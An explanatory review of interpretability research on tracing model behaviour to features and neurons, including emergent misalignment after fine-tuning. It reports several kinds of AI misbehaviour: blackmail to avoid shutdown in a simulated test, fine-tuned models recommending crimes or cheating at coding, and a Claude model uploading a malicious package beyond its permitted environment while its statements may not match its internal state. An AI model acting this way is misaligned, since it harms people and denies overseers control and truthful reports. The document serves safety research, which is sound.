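TWERA = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

V is the weight from s to t that applies to every prompt. The fraction is the average strength of s when t is active, with more weight where t is strong. If V is 0.8 but the two features are never active together, the result is 0. If V is 0.3 and the fraction is 2, the result is 0.6. The measure misses features that work by suppressing others, since a feature is rarely active at the same time as those it suppresses.

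To see whether this information helps a reader, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different information. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
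|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. In a group of five, adding the downstream features would move the right one from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4. The gain is modest, and with only ten groups, it could easily be larger or smaller on other features.

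### Choosing what to steer

Anthropic also used downstream connections to choose a feature for steering. In a simulated test, an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation. It was also the only one of these features that made the model blackmail the person when strengthened. Someone monitoring the model could watch this feature first.

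*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds transcoders and attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. Each graph explains one feature at one step of generating an image, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a single GPU.

The researchers used the graphs to choose features to change, then had people label pairs of images without telling them which image came from the altered model. In one test, they tried to correct the model's habit of giving an object its usual colour. With the same limit on changes, changing features from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active alongside the target. The second comparison is more useful because it shows a benefit from tracing influence over seeing which features occur together.

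These are temporary changes to a running model. None of the experiments on Haiku used a graph to change its weights or training data.

### Automatic descriptions

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling and grouping. It builds its graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoder features, and scores the neurons with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

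ADAG gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next words. The profile captures distant influences that a list of activating texts can miss. Beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain most neurons' activity.

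Neurons belong together if both halves of their profiles are similar. If p is the similarity of their inputs and q the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero, the combined score is

2pq / (p + q)

Two neurons with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 score 0.45. If their effects on the output are opposed, q is 0 and so is the score, however similar their inputs. When a group is used for steering, the effects of opposed neurons in it would partly cancel. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposed effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

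A language model then writes descriptions of each group, and a second model predicts the group's profile from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. On questions about state capitals like the one about Dallas, human descriptions of inputs averaged 0.779 and automatic ones 0.774. For effects on the output, human descriptions averaged 0.648 and automatic ones 0.812.

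Some automatic descriptions were much worse than the human ones. The input description for the group that promotes "Austin" scored 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the human description. The score measures only how well a description predicts the attributions, so a good description of a wrong attribution would still score well. Interventions provide a separate check. Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons responsible for a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, and could steer the behaviour through them.

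### Learned features or the model's own neurons

One reason to use learned features instead of neurons is that some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A second network is then needed to separate the concepts. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features outperformed neurons on every measure they used, much as sparse autoencoder features did in the SHIFT experiments.

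In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data with newer architectural improvements, and found 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

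Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) The audits are preliminary, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", later came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one function that has branched out, but someone who saw only the activating texts might count two.

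A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. The second result is stronger evidence, because random text is an easy comparison.

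Describing neurons by their effects can also make them look less like mixtures of unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

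Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's error rose by just 2.9%. In the main published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this leaves a shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, which is the share someone would have to read.

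inneratom-ai also applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But a large model could have perfectly legible neurons and still use too many at once for anyone to follow. Haiku's transcoder uses only about 235 features per token, although it also reproduces its model less accurately.

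Other researchers accept part of each view. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress many concepts into the running total between layers, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons. One of her reasons is that parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. She and her coauthors in Bushnaq et al. nevertheless decompose the weights because, they argue, neurons don't always correspond to single computations.

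Adjusting a model through its neurons has the advantage of requiring no extra training or labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The choice of unit may matter less for the graph itself. For the Dallas question, graphs built from Llama's neurons show the same two steps as graphs built from Haiku's transcoder features. Using neurons also avoids the transcoder's reconstruction errors. But ADAG, too, blocks attribution through queries and keys, so its graphs don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another.

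## Finding the features behind misaligned answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add faults to a model as well as remove them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers looked for the cause among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), first by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning and later by attribution.

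### Bad advice about cars

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets, asked each copy 44 varied questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

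In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. A copy trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

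Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it text to imitate. Rewarding incorrect answers made this model misaligned too, and it sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens an unpleasant character, because a model imitating that character is more likely to give such advice. The character's other habits then appear in the model's answers on other subjects.

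### Comparing activations before and after

To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then used a procedure known as model diffing:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and measure how much each feature's average activation rose.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of them, and keep those that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
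4. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction and check that misalignment falls.
5. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

This left ten features. The strongest, called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the copy trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Steering with "toxic persona" produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

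The features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause misalignment. For example, fine-tuning might raise a feature for blunt phrasing by 5 with no effect on malice, and raise a persona feature by only 1 with a large effect. In Wang and colleagues' results, the "toxic persona" feature had only the tenth-largest rise, and none of the nine features above it was among the ten that steered misalignment most strongly. One of those ten ranked 573rd. The steering test covered only the top 1,000 features, so it would have missed any cause ranked lower.

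Model diffing also needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. More extensive training between them would change many features for unrelated reasons and make the ranking less useful.

### Scoring pairs of answers

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the first two steps with attribution, which needs only the faulty model. Their method works on prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly:

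1. Sample a bad answer C and a good answer C′ to the same prompt.
2. For each token of the prompt, record the activation a at a middle layer. Then compute g, the gradient with respect to a of the log-loss on C (the negative logarithm of C's probability).
3. Score each feature at each token:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

4. Average δ over the tokens of the prompt.
5. Do the same for C′ and subtract its score from C's.
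6. Average the difference over many pairs.

Here d is the feature's direction and ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The score estimates, to first order, how much mean-ablating the feature would raise the loss, so a positive δ means the feature made the answer more probable.

Suppose three features have these values at one token:

| Feature | (a − ā) · d | g · d, bad answer | g · d, good answer | δ, bad answer | δ, good answer | Difference |
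|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Health | 8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Threats | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The health feature has the highest score for the bad answer, but it supports the good answer equally, so subtracting the two scores cancels it out. The threats feature has the steepest gradient, but it is at its average level, so it contributes nothing. That leaves only the outrage feature, whose difference of 1.6 implies that ablating it at this token would make the bad answer about five times less probable relative to the good one.

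The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so the subtraction gives the estimated effect on the log of the ratio of C's probability to C′'s. This log ratio plays the same role for whole answers as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" does in the name task.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing simplify the calculation by ignoring the SAE's encoder and measuring how far the whole activation points along d. Two features with nearly the same direction therefore get nearly the same score, even if only one of them is active in the SAE.

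### One feature at the top of both lists

The first case study used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and selected the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. Many of these features had directions close to those of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

The second experiment used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. This experiment used 148 pairs of answers and again took the top 100 features.

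They then steered with each feature separately, subtracting it from the faulty model and adding it to a model without the fault, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. In both case studies, attribution found more features that could increase or decrease the behaviour, and the average effect was larger.

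The same feature ranked first in both case studies. It was most active on heated political argument, and its direction was close to those of "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", so it was named the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases of any feature tested.

This is surprising, because agreeing too readily with a user seems very different from recommending crimes. In both cases, the feature may have encouraged the model to endorse beliefs in extreme language. The shared feature doesn't show that the two faults have the same cause in training.

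### What steering confirms

Steering is a useful check on the scores because it uses new answers, so a feature can't pass merely because it favours the wording of the 35 bad answers in the sample. But steering tests only the features that attribution selected, so it can't show how many causes attribution missed.

Steering can also push a feature well beyond its usual range, whereas δ estimates the effect of returning it to its average. As with rewriting facts, a strong push can change an answer through a mechanism the model wasn't using. Adding the provocative feature to a model without the fault therefore shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that it caused the original bad answers. Ablating the feature on the original prompts and comparing the change in each answer's probability with δ would test the attribution more directly.

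Subtracting a feature from the faulty model tests something closer to what a developer wants to know, but a successful repair doesn't identify the cause either. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features whose activations fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that repaired the fine-tuned models when restored caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model.

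This can happen if, for example, a model misbehaves whenever its persona feature is stronger than its assistant feature. Suppose the persona feature has a strength of 0 and the assistant feature 3 in the original model, and fine-tuning changes these to 2 and 0. Restoring the assistant feature to 3 repairs the fine-tuned model, but setting it to 0 in the original doesn't make it misbehave, because the persona feature is also 0. OpenAI accordingly describes the persona features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

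OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short.

### Where the gradient is flat

Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that δ, like other first-order estimates, is inaccurate where the gradient is flat. They suggest using integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation there.

Subtracting the good answer's score removes one source of this error. Suppose a model can give only two answers, the log odds of the bad one are 6, and one feature adds 8 to them. Ablating the feature would lower the log odds to −2 and raise the loss on the bad answer by 2.12. But the model is already almost certain to give the bad answer, so the loss is nearly flat at that point and the gradient estimate of the rise is only 0.02. The loss on the good answer would fall by 5.88, but the estimated fall is 7.98. Both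 estimates are wrong, but the difference between the two estimated changes is 8, which is exactly how much the log odds fall.

In the example, this works because the feature has a linear effect on the log odds. Subtraction doesn't help if the feature acts through a saturated attention weight or another part of the network where the output barely changes with the input.

### Repair with good examples

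Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repaired a misaligned model by training it further on secure code, and did not use any of these features. The model was a GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They reported that 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment to 0%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps.

The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Good examples from another subject may therefore suppress the wider misbehaviour more than the original fault.

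Anyone who knew the fine-tuning data was bad could have tried this without an SAE. For the model that endorsed users' beliefs, Dupre la Tour and Mossing report only the steering tests.

Features might be more useful for detecting misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect fine-tuning examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature's activation rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

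A developer could respond to such a warning by inspecting the data, but it might be simpler to inspect the data without waiting for one. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. Monitoring features would help most with subtle errors that someone reading the examples might miss.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning had been brief. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise from the list that they were important.

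### Blocking a direction during training

A developer may want to keep the bad examples because they also teach something useful. Two methods are meant to stop training on these examples from strengthening an unwanted direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction from the activations throughout training, so strengthening it can't reduce the error. Preventative steering adds the direction, which can be a persona vector representing a character trait, during training and stops adding it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change as much towards it to fit the examples.

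Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the total push towards the trained answers from 0 to 5. It can do this through a broad persona direction, which contributes p, or through a narrow route that affects only questions about cars, which contributes n. Gradient descent on the squared error (5 − p − n)² raises p and n equally.

| Training | p learned | n learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| With p ablated | 0 | 5 |
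| With steering of 2 along p | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With steering of 5 along p | 0 | 0 |

Ablation forces the model to learn the narrow route. Weak steering leaves part of the persona in the weights, and strong steering prevents the model from learning either route. Real examples also contain facts and formats that a persona direction can't supply, so a steered model would still have those to learn.

Both methods depend on choosing the right directions. If there were a second persona direction, q, ordinary training would raise p, q and n to about 1.7 each. Ablating only p would raise q to 2.5 instead, so blocking one persona would strengthen the other. The ten features that Wang and colleagues found make this a realistic concern.

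Attribution could therefore matter more here than for repair with good examples. But both of OpenAI's methods need a model that already misbehaves, so a developer would have to fine-tune once to find the directions, then start again with those directions blocked.

### Investigating real incidents

By 2026, companies also had to explain misbehaviour that nobody had planted. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to present-day safety work, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a related aim, which it calls a "science of misalignment". Lindsey adds that a model's written reasoning may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its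 reasoning down.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

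To test whether this stated belief explained the model's actions, the investigators edited the transcript and reran the model from the point of the edit. In one test, they added evidence that the target was real shortly before the model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which the model said the target was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the original upload plan. The model's recent actions also influenced what it did next. A reminder of the task's limits stopped 90% of runs when it came last in the transcript, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

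The investigators also used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, but for 44 of them the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic concluded only that the evidence weakly suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Anthropic had been more definite about other reckless actions in its earlier system card for Mythos 5, which reported that the model was aware they were transgressive. A second investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

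What a model represented when it acted doesn't explain how training produced the behaviour, so Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning, in which a model justifies ignoring a constraint to reach a convenient conclusion. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, so the rewards were probably not teaching the habit directly. Anthropic found no single root cause.

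They did find a likely contributor. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

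To investigate, Anthropic resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks. It then compared the models on 12 simulated scenarios, using a language model to score biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the middle of training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

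Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. The released version's training had also added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the missing tasks may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic has since expanded its set of these tasks. The evidence that the tasks help came from retraining the model and testing its behaviour, not from interpreting its activations.
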